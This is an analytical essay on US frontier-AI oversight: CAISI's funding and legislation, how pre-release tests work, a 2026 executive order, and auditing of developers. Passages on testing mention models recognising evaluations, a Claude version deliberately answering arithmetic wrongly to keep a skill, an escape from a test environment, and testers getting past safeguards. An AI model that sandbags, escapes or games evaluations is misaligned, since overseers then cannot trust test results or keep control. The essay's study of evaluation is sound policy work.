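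The table compares these amounts with the budget of CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, and with some industry figures. The industry figures date from 2023 or come from state law, and spending on frontier models has grown greatly since the hearing.

| What the money is for | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Roll Call |
| CAISI's funds in 2026, with the loan | About $15 million | Transformer |
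| Britain's institute, per year | Roughly $80 million to $90 million | Calculated from ABC News and Transformer |
| Training one leading model in 2023 | About $100 million | Bengio, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record |
| Google's investment in Anthropic by July 2023 | $300 million | Press reports Hawley cited, in the same record |
| Yearly revenue above which California counts a developer as large | $500 million | SB 53 |

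The British figure is a range because the two sources make different comparisons. The Associated Press article puts the British budget at about eight times CAISI's $10 million, while Transformer puts it at almost six times CAISI's budget, apparently counting the loan. Transformer adds that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

Testing a finished model costs much less than training one. A few dozen very good people can learn a lot about Heron in a few weeks. But CAISI's budget also has to cover tests of Chinese models and models from several American companies, as well as guidelines, standards and the research on measurement that Amodei thought was missing. The AI companies compete for the same specialists and can pay them far more.

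Transformer found a hint that CAISI's size limits its work. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with three models in 2026 credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This evidence is weak, because CAISI may have reported faults that the companies kept private.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. A company has reason to want this, because a good result from a respected government laboratory can help it, and CAISI has no power to punish it for a bad one.

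### The bill to put CAISI into law

CAISI exists because one Commerce Secretary created it and the next chose to keep it, so a later one could close it without asking Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has tried to prevent that by writing CAISI into law. MeriTalk traces the idea to a bipartisan House task force he helped lead in the previous Congress.

His first attempt was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have established CAISI in law and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Most Democrats found its three-year override of state AI laws too broad. The two representatives then tried to pass pieces of the draft separately.

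The part about CAISI became H.R. 9363, the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on 18 June with one Democrat and three other Republicans. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the same initials.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately, so CAISI could receive less. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, said he also wanted a higher sum, Roll Call reported. According to Transformer, a House rule stops a bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. Obernolte also offered and withdrew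 an amendment to lift the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

The bill would make CAISI's position more secure but leave its work roughly unchanged. It calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority or money. Some members of the committee had discussed moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's main purpose, economic growth, can conflict with safety.

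The bill then appears to have stalled. It had gained a seventh co-sponsor by mid-July, but as of late August PolicyRisk's *HR9363* (2026) listed no roll-call vote. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) records no step after the committee's approval. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

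A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but not necessarily independent. The larger draft would have the Commerce Secretary appoint the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The president can fire the secretary, so a future White House could probably still remove a director it disliked, as happened with Burns.

### A measurement agency or a regulator

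The case for putting the testers in NIST is mostly about trust. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asking for more money call NIST "trusted and impartial" and cite its century of work on standards. An engineer at Alder can probably speak more freely to a NIST scientist than to an inspector who might fine the company, and Alder has less reason to have lawyers review every document first. Another argument is that as long as tests are unreliable, a regulator that depends on them will hold back some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones.

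The objection is that Alder can ignore CAISI's findings, because neither companies nor other parts of the government have any legal duty to act on them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration shows that one agency can both test and regulate. It crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets binding standards. But it can buy those cars from dealers, while nobody can buy Heron before Alder releases it. To test a model before release, an agency needs either the company's goodwill or a legal right to access it.

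In 2023 it was reasonable to start with measurement, since a regulator would have had few good tests to rely on. The arrangement has worked less well since then. A body without enforcement power can still be useful if it publishes frank findings that customers, investors, reporters and legislators can act on. CAISI gave up much of that usefulness when it stopped publishing, without gaining any enforcement power.

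Congress could fix this without creating the agency Blumenthal wanted. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can demand evidence and publishes its conclusions, but it leaves rules and penalties to other agencies. With similar powers, CAISI could require Alder to hand over Heron before release and then publish its findings. Alder could still release Heron once the findings were public. CAISI would need to withhold some details, because a full account of how Heron helps with a pathogen would itself be dangerous. Engineers might also be less frank with testers who could compel them to answer.

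## Testing a model before release: access, methods and what the results can show

Amodei wanted developers to test models at regular checkpoints during training as well as before release, with outside organisations and national security experts in government running some of the tests. But he warned that the science of testing AI was far behind that of testing cars and aircraft. He told Blumenthal that if nobody can measure a risk, all the regulatory machinery around it will be "a rubber stamp" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

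Amodei seems to have been right. An official who has to reject unsafe models but cannot tell them from safe ones will end up approving any model with the correct paperwork. He also acknowledged that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and wrote that this might be necessary. Compulsory tests would have cost Anthropic, which already tested its models, less than they would have cost a rival that did no testing, but that doesn't weaken the argument.

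A tester has to get access to Heron, choose which dangers to look for, draw out everything it can do, compare the results with a baseline, decide what result is unacceptable, and report the findings. A mistake in an early step usually spoils the later ones.

### Getting access

Alder's simplest option is to give the testers an account. They send Heron questions over the internet as any customer would, and the model stays on Alder's computers. That protects Alder's secrets, but the testers see Heron only with its safeguards on, so they may not know whether it was unable to do a task or refused. They learn much more from a version without safeguards and from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Unless a law requires it to provide this access, Alder decides what to give the testers, how early they get Heron, and whether they get the version it means to sell.

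AISI first gained access in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

Later that year AISI and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They looked at hacking, biology and software development, and compared each model with others already on sale. They also got past Claude's safeguards in most cases, using methods already public. Both reports came out after the models went on sale, and the testers cautioned that their time and resources had been limited.

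CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies to five. Meta and Amazon, which had made the White House commitments in 2023, were not among them. The new agreements cover tests before and after release and allow developers to hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

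The table shows results on hacking tasks from four government tests. The tasks differ, so scores can't be compared across rows.

| Model | Testers and timing | Result on hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | AISI and the British institute, before release in October 2024 | 32.5% of 40 public challenges; best comparison model 35% |
| OpenAI o1 | The same two, before release in December 2024 | 45% of 40 public challenges; best comparison model 35% |
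| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, April 2026, after release | 32% of 285 hard challenges, estimated from a sample; GPT-5.5 71% |
| Kimi K3 | CAISI and the British institute, July 2026, after launch | 32% on a test of turning software flaws into attacks; GLM-5.2 24% |

The two American models are long obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. Since 2024, the government appears to have published no comparable pre-release report on an American model, though it has published several reports on Chinese models already in use. The Kimi K3 assessment came out in July, a month after the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing, so the halt probably did not apply to Chinese models.

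The timing of that assessment was unusual. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The testers reported on 23 July, when customers could already use the model but nobody could yet download a permanent copy. Moonshot had no duty to wait for the report or to read it.

Access has also widened outside government. By September 2026, leading companies had promised to let outside evaluators see their operations. As the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, evaluators with access still have to produce reliable evidence.

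### Choosing which dangers to look for

Amodei wanted tests to cover national security risks from biology, hacking and radiological materials first. He thought they could also cover bias, false information, privacy, child safety, copyright and a model's ability to escape human control. He expected the government to be most useful where it had special expertise. Some of the knowledge needed to write good test questions about weapons is secret, so a company can't easily write them alone.

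The published tests of 2026 have a different emphasis. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Only the hacking benchmark measures a danger directly. The others mostly compare China's best model with America's, which is useful but helps little in deciding whether a release is safe. In its assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI also reported a "CCP alignment score", where CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.

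Testers mostly find the dangers they test for. If Heron is unusually good at chemistry but CAISI tests it only on hacking and mathematics, CAISI will report no problems and miss the real danger. Testing chemistry too would require hiring chemists and spending more time, and CAISI has little money for either.

The choice of benchmarks can also make a model look more capable than it is. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's results suggested a gap of about eight months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those with inconvenient results, and some of its tasks had never been public.

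Keeping those tasks private seems to have affected the results. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, V4 scored 74 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. One explanation is that V4's training data included public questions or close copies of them. But PortBench also tests a different skill, translating whole programs from one programming language to another, so the wider gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained V4 on the answers.

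### Drawing out the model's full ability

A test score is a lower limit on what a model can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, or because the tester gave it bad instructions, no tools or too little time. Testers therefore try to get the best performance they can, a practice called elicitation. They switch off refusals, put the model inside a program that lets it run commands and see the results, let it work at length, and repeat the task many times. A thorough tester might also train the model further on similar tasks, since someone who stole the weights could do the same.

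*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with closed American models whose safeguards the testers had disabled. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In the longest test, the model started with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines and tried to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven attempts out of ten.

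Ten attempts is not many. Suppose Kimi K3 really succeeds one time in ten. The chance that it would fail ten times in a row is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

so about a third of the time, the testers would have reported that it never completed the attack. A criminal who can afford a few hundred attempts won't mind a success rate of 10 per cent. NIST guidance on the statistics of these tests, known as AI 800-3, recommends that evaluators adopt an explicit statistical model for their results, which would help readers see this kind of uncertainty.

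A model's score also depends on how many tokens it is allowed to use. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI capped the hacking challenges and PortBench at one million tokens, by a weighted count. It acknowledged that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thought the likely causes were differences in instructions, supporting software and token budgets. Two competent testers can therefore give the same model different scores on the same questions, which is a serious weakness if a low score is the reason for releasing Heron.

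Good elicitation takes time. Anthropic's biology study took six months with specialists on hand. Testers examining a finished model before release usually have weeks or less, and they spend some of that time getting their software to work with it. If Alder keeps training Heron during the tests, the testers' results may be accurate only for a version that is never released. The checkpoints Amodei proposed during training would help, because testers could prepare their methods on early versions and use the last weeks to test what had changed.

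Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Test problems tend to be tidier than real work, with an invented company and a flaw that is easy to find, and models trained on much of the internet have been trained on many such problems. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote during one exercise that it thought the evaluators were testing it.

Testers can misjudge what a model will do if it behaves better in the test than it will with customers, and they can misjudge what it is able to do if it performs badly on purpose. In December 2024 Apollo Research, an evaluation group, reported that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. Apollo had constructed that situation for the test, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible but is little evidence of how common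 it is.

Testers can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or make the tests look more like ordinary work. They can also train the model intensively on the task, which probably makes it hard for the model to keep failing on purpose. None of these methods is certain to work. Realistic tests are also risky because a model that can reach the real internet may do so, as an escape from a test environment in July 2026 showed.

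### Comparing the score with something

The most informative way to test whether a model helps people make weapons is to compare people who have the model with people who don't. Testers recruit two groups of novices, give one group Heron and the other a search engine, and see how far each gets with harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. The difference between the groups measures how much the model helps beyond Google and textbooks, which was Amodei's concern in 2023. These tests are expensive and slow, and they need many participants to detect a modest effect.

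Comparing one model with another is much quicker, and CAISI does it with a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and

probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the full table of successes and failures. It then puts ability on a scale where 400 more points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a task are about 14 times those of V4. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

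The method ranks models well, but a model's rank doesn't show how dangerous it is. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 opens with the finding that the model is significantly weaker than the American frontier. Further down, the testers conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own, if somebody directs it and gives it initial access. The second finding matters much more to the owner of a small company. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attack, so success there overstates what Kimi K3 could do to a well-run network.

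Comparing Heron with models people can already buy may hide a gradual increase in danger. Each model in a long series may be only slightly better than the one before, so each passes even as the danger keeps growing. A baseline of people working without any AI model does not shift with each new release.

### Setting a pass mark and reporting the result

Amodei wanted models to have to pass tests, which requires someone to define what counts as failing. The published government tests provide scores and comparisons, but none defines a failing result.

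Russell told the senators that nuclear regulators once required a reactor's designer to show that it would suffer a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years. He said the standard later rose to a million years, then to ten million. Tests alone could not give that kind of assurance for AI. A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that Heron's safeguards fail on fewer than one dangerous request in a million, testers would need to try about three million varied requests without a failure. Attackers would still look for requests that the testers had not thought of. Reactor designers also rely on a scientific understanding of their materials and designs, and Russell thought the corresponding understanding of AI systems was in its infancy.

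A more practical pass mark would let Alder release Heron if the model can't give meaningful help with a pathogen even with its safeguards off, or if Alder shows that the safeguards hold up against skilled people who try to get round them. The second condition is harder to meet. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI used a common method of getting round refusals and found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Even 8 per cent would be a poor result for a model that could really help with a weapon. Elected officials or a regulator should set the highest acceptable rate, because that is a judgement about how much risk the public should bear.

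The testers then have to report their findings, first to Alder so that it can fix faults before anyone exploits them. Officials need the findings before the release date, and customers would like them by then too. The 2026 assessments of Chinese models set a decent standard for the public version. They give the benchmarks, working budgets and main limitations, but no instructions that an attacker could use. Reports on models from cooperative companies are harder to keep impartial, because a tester who depends on Alder's goodwill for access to the next model has a reason to go easy on this one. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found that doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence persisted as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outsiders.

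### The order of June 2026 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It moved responsibility for pre-release testing to the Treasury, the Pentagon acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security, with a 60-day deadline. The order gives NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, only a consulting role and does not mention CAISI. Even that role was added after the May draft, which did not include the Commerce Secretary in the process, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

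The departments had to create a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are above it. The departments also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its unfinished model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners". These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

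The 30 days in the order come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though press accounts usually describe them as a period before public release. Since the partners are meant to have the model before the public does, the government might see Heron considerably more than 30 days before ordinary customers do. But the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer three days and still be taking part.

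On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the framework itself is unclassified but that the White House has kept it private, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that the framework was still unpublished.

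The rough scope of the tests is known. They concern offensive hacking, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. More than a dozen companies sent representatives to a closed meeting at the White House on 4 August, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Two people who attended said that presidential advisers had told the companies that open-weight models would be exempt for now. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Gao also reported that those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the plan may not have been complete.

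Two of these choices are hard to defend on safety grounds. Amodei considered biology the gravest near-term danger, and the framework apparently leaves it out. CAISI may test for it under its separate agreements, but it has not published results for American models. The exemption for open-weight models also seems backwards, because a developer cannot take those models back after release. Defenders of the exemption can argue that closed models reach the same capabilities months before the best open ones, which is a fair point as long as the gap lasts and the government acts on what it learns from the closed models. Even then, an open model that anyone can run in private poses a different danger from an equally capable closed model that its maker monitors.

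### What needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Once questions are public, they end up in training data, and the scores no longer reliably measure a model's abilities. Attackers can also learn from questions about real attacks. There is some reason to keep the threshold for review secret too, because a developer that knew it could tune a model to score just below it and avoid the review. Companies will also share more about an unreleased product if they trust the government to keep the information confidential.

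These arguments don't apply to the framework itself. The government could publish which kinds of danger the tests cover, how long the tests last, which models are exempt, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result, all without revealing any test questions. It has already chosen not to classify this information, so it can hardly argue that publishing it would endanger national security.

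Because the process is private, a company that was not at the August meeting can't find out what participation involves, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat a favoured company more gently than one they dislike. That worry is reasonable, given that the White House removed a CAISI director partly because he had worked at Anthropic. Gao reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the meeting to ask for its criteria, complaining that companies faced shifting instructions instead of clear rules. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues more broadly for verifiable evidence over "institutional faith". *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) noted that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, even though many of its details were confidential.

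A sensible compromise would be to publish the framework now, keep the questions and thresholds secret, and release a summary of each model's results the day that model goes on sale. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that such a summary can describe the results frankly without being dangerous.

### Delay, leaks and false assurance

The companies' main complaint is delay. BGR reports that the May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days, and that some in the industry pushed for 14. If CAISI is right that the best American models lead China's by about eight months, a 30-day wait would use up at most an eighth of that lead, and a 90-day wait more than a third. Even an eighth is probably too high, because Alder can test and polish Heron while the government examines it, and can start on its next model. So a 30-day wait seems a small burden on companies, though a six-month wait would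 not be.

The delay also holds up repairs. Under the order's wording, trusted partners get access to the model only after the government's period ends. Those partners include the people who would use it to find and repair flaws in hospitals, banks and power grids. Each week of government testing postpones that work, which matters if a foreign rival or a criminal group is close to having a similar model. The two periods could overlap instead.

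Testing before release also creates a risk of leaks. The Congressional Research Service warns that a government office that collects unreleased models, or detailed descriptions of them, becomes a target for spies. The order calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, but these are difficult to put into practice. Testers can reduce the risk by leaving the weights on Alder's computers. But then Alder may be able to see the test questions, and the government would be trusting a private company with classified material. Testing inside a sealed facility, on hardware that neither side controls alone, would protect both the weights and the questions, though it would be more expensive and less convenient.

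Good results can also give false assurance, because few customers will ask what the examination covered. Under the August framework, it would cover hacking, last up to 30 days and use a secret standard. A good result means only that the testers, with the tools and time they had, found no problem. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. The best protection is probably to make every report state what the testers did not examine, and to keep testing after release.

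The last objection is that a developer can sell a model without passing the tests. The secret threshold only determines which models the government would like to see, so Alder could do badly and still release Heron the next day.

In practice Alder might not dare. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that the arrangement amounts to soft compliance, because a model's maker cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that the model threatens national security. The Commerce Department had restricted two Anthropic models within weeks of the order, so companies had a recent example. That pressure gives the tests some force, but it is a poor substitute for a pass mark, because Alder would know that a bad result could bring trouble without knowing which result, what kind of trouble, or how to appeal.

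## Auditing the model and its developer

An audit can catch problems that no test of Heron would reveal, because it also covers Alder itself.

In his opening statement, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Bengio proposed that licensed developers have standard duties to assess and reduce harm, and be required to allow independent audits. If Alder refused an audit, it would break the terms of its licence and could lose the right to release Heron.

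Blumenthal left open who the auditors should be. He listed ideas he thought were gaining support in both parties, including testing and auditing by "objective third parties" or, "preferably", by the new agency he hoped to create.

Russell told the senators that stock markets would collapse if companies could make up their quarterly figures, so outside accountants check them under regulation. He was talking about false information in elections, but the comparison fits AI developers fairly well, because the public can't see inside Alder, just as investors can't see a company's books. It fits the audit itself less well, because an accountant can ask a bank how much money is in an account, but nobody can confirm in the same way that a model is safe.

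### What an auditor can examine

An auditor can examine the model, the developer's safety procedures, or whether the developer keeps its own promises. Each requires different access.

An auditor can prove that the model is dangerous with ordinary queries, since one usable set of pathogen instructions is enough proof. The auditor needs the version without safeguards and the model's written reasoning, as a tester does, to find dangers those queries miss. To look for goals that Heron hides during tests, the auditor would also want the weights and access to the network's calculations as it runs. Researchers are still learning to read those calculations, so this access helps less than one might expect.

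The auditor should also confirm that Alder sells the version it had tested. One way is to compute a fingerprint of the tested file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and compare it with the fingerprint of the file running on Alder's servers. The check takes little effort and its result is hard to dispute, but the auditor needs access to the servers.

Auditing safety procedures requires access to records and staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends looking beyond any single system to the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally, protects information and makes safety decisions. A case at OpenAI supports this recommendation. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before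 one of its systems hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The report relied partly on company emails. Testing a model would not have revealed those emails, but an auditor who could read internal messages and talk to engineers in private might have found the problem first.

Auditors can't read everything, so they take samples. Suppose Alder requires a senior engineer to approve every request to copy Heron's weights, and 2 per cent of the copies had no approval. If the auditor checks 100 records at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

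1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

That is decent for a few days' work. But if Alder picks the 100 records, the calculation is worthless.

Auditors also have to get evidence from its source. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. For several years its auditor, EY, had accepted documents from Wirecard and a trustee without checking directly with a Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. An AI auditor makes the same mistake if it accepts Alder's summary of its security logs without looking at the logs.

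The auditor checks a developer's promises by comparing its public statements with internal documents. These statements can include policies on how the company will test for severe risks and guard against them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies that had published such policies. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models.

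METR has also compared the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In the public version, released in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But most readers would probably have imagined a figure further below two, and only someone with both versions could correct them.

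If auditors check only whether developers kept their promises, developers have a reason to make vaguer ones. A company that promises a specific test by a specific date may fail the audit, but it would nearly always pass if it had promised only to "give significant attention" to the danger.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts for years. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work. An Andersen partner who refused to approve the accounts would have put $52 million a year at risk.

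Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. At listed companies, a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers who produced the figures, now hires the auditor and sets the fee, though the company still pays it. The act also bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it created a board to inspect the auditors.

Better evidence on payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the real ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements.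 These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing how the auditors were paid.

An AI auditor could face more pressure than an accountant to avoid angering a client. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a specialist firm that angers Alder might lose a fifth of its market, and the other developers would notice.

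A public assessor wouldn't depend on Alder for business. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with roughly five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. But a public assessor could come to depend on the White House, a concern that PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported about CAISSI.

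A sensible compromise would be to copy Gujarat's auditing system. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign each one an auditor and recheck some of the audits. That body could be quite small. It would still need protection from political pressure, but corrupting every auditor would be harder than pressuring a single office.

### The standard, the report and the bad result

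Accountants can check most transactions against detailed rules, but AI auditors have only a few state laws, some general computer security standards and the developers' own policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make clear what an audit can and cannot conclude. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These levels would stop Alder from presenting a two-week review as a thorough investigation, but they would not determine how much risk is acceptable.

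Somebody also has to decide how much of the audit report the public may read. Alder has a fair claim to keep its training methods from rivals, and nobody should publish a working attack. But a developer that can remove secrets from a report can use the same power to hide embarrassing findings, and readers can't tell which it has done. An auditor could send the full version to a public body that rules on disputed cuts. At the very least, the auditor should be free to disclose that the developer removed something and whether the conclusions depended on it.

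In finance, an auditor who won't approve a company's accounts can frighten lenders and bring in the regulator. For AI, the law could require Alder to respond to a bad audit by fixing the fault by a deadline, telling an official, or delaying a release. Under Bengio's plan, a developer could have lost its licence. California already has an indirect way to act on a bad audit, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If an auditor reported that a company had ignored its framework, the state's attorney general could use the report as a starting point for an investigation.

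### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions instead. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can require narrow redactions. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and less freedom to publish.

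METR published its first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. It opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

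So readers got a verdict they largely could not check. That is better than an edited verdict, and the notice let them see how much was missing. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were quite uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, so the redactions matter more than they would if the evidence were clear.

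In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

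Gyges wrote in September, a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the complaint. Under Anthropic's own test of independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR has relied mainly on donations, so it is in a much better position than Andersen was with Enron. Friendship is harder to regulate in such a small field, because a rule strict enough for accountants might disqualify most of the people who understand these models.

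Gyges is right about authority. When Amodei proposed the arrangement, he compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't remove them. Anthropic could end METR's access, and the main consequence would be bad publicity.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements covering four groups: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems; Transluce, which builds tools for examining models' behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. The table compares these arrangements with the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September.

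| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the outsiders | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope for each group | Only broad requirements |
| Who controls the report | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto | The groups publish; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | A committee of the company's board reviews it |
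| Announced penalty for a bad result | None | None | None |

OpenAI's choice of four groups brings in a wider range of skills, and no single group has to do the whole job. But each group sees only its agreed part, so they could all miss a problem that falls between two scopes. The delays matter too, because holding a report until three months after a new model's release can have much the same effect as vetoing it.

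### The 31 December deadline

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, in early October. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* describes it as a four-member team that will coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) reports that Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

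The presidential task force is not a regulator. Congress did not create it, and its members have only the powers of their own offices. Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies and does not regulate commercial products.

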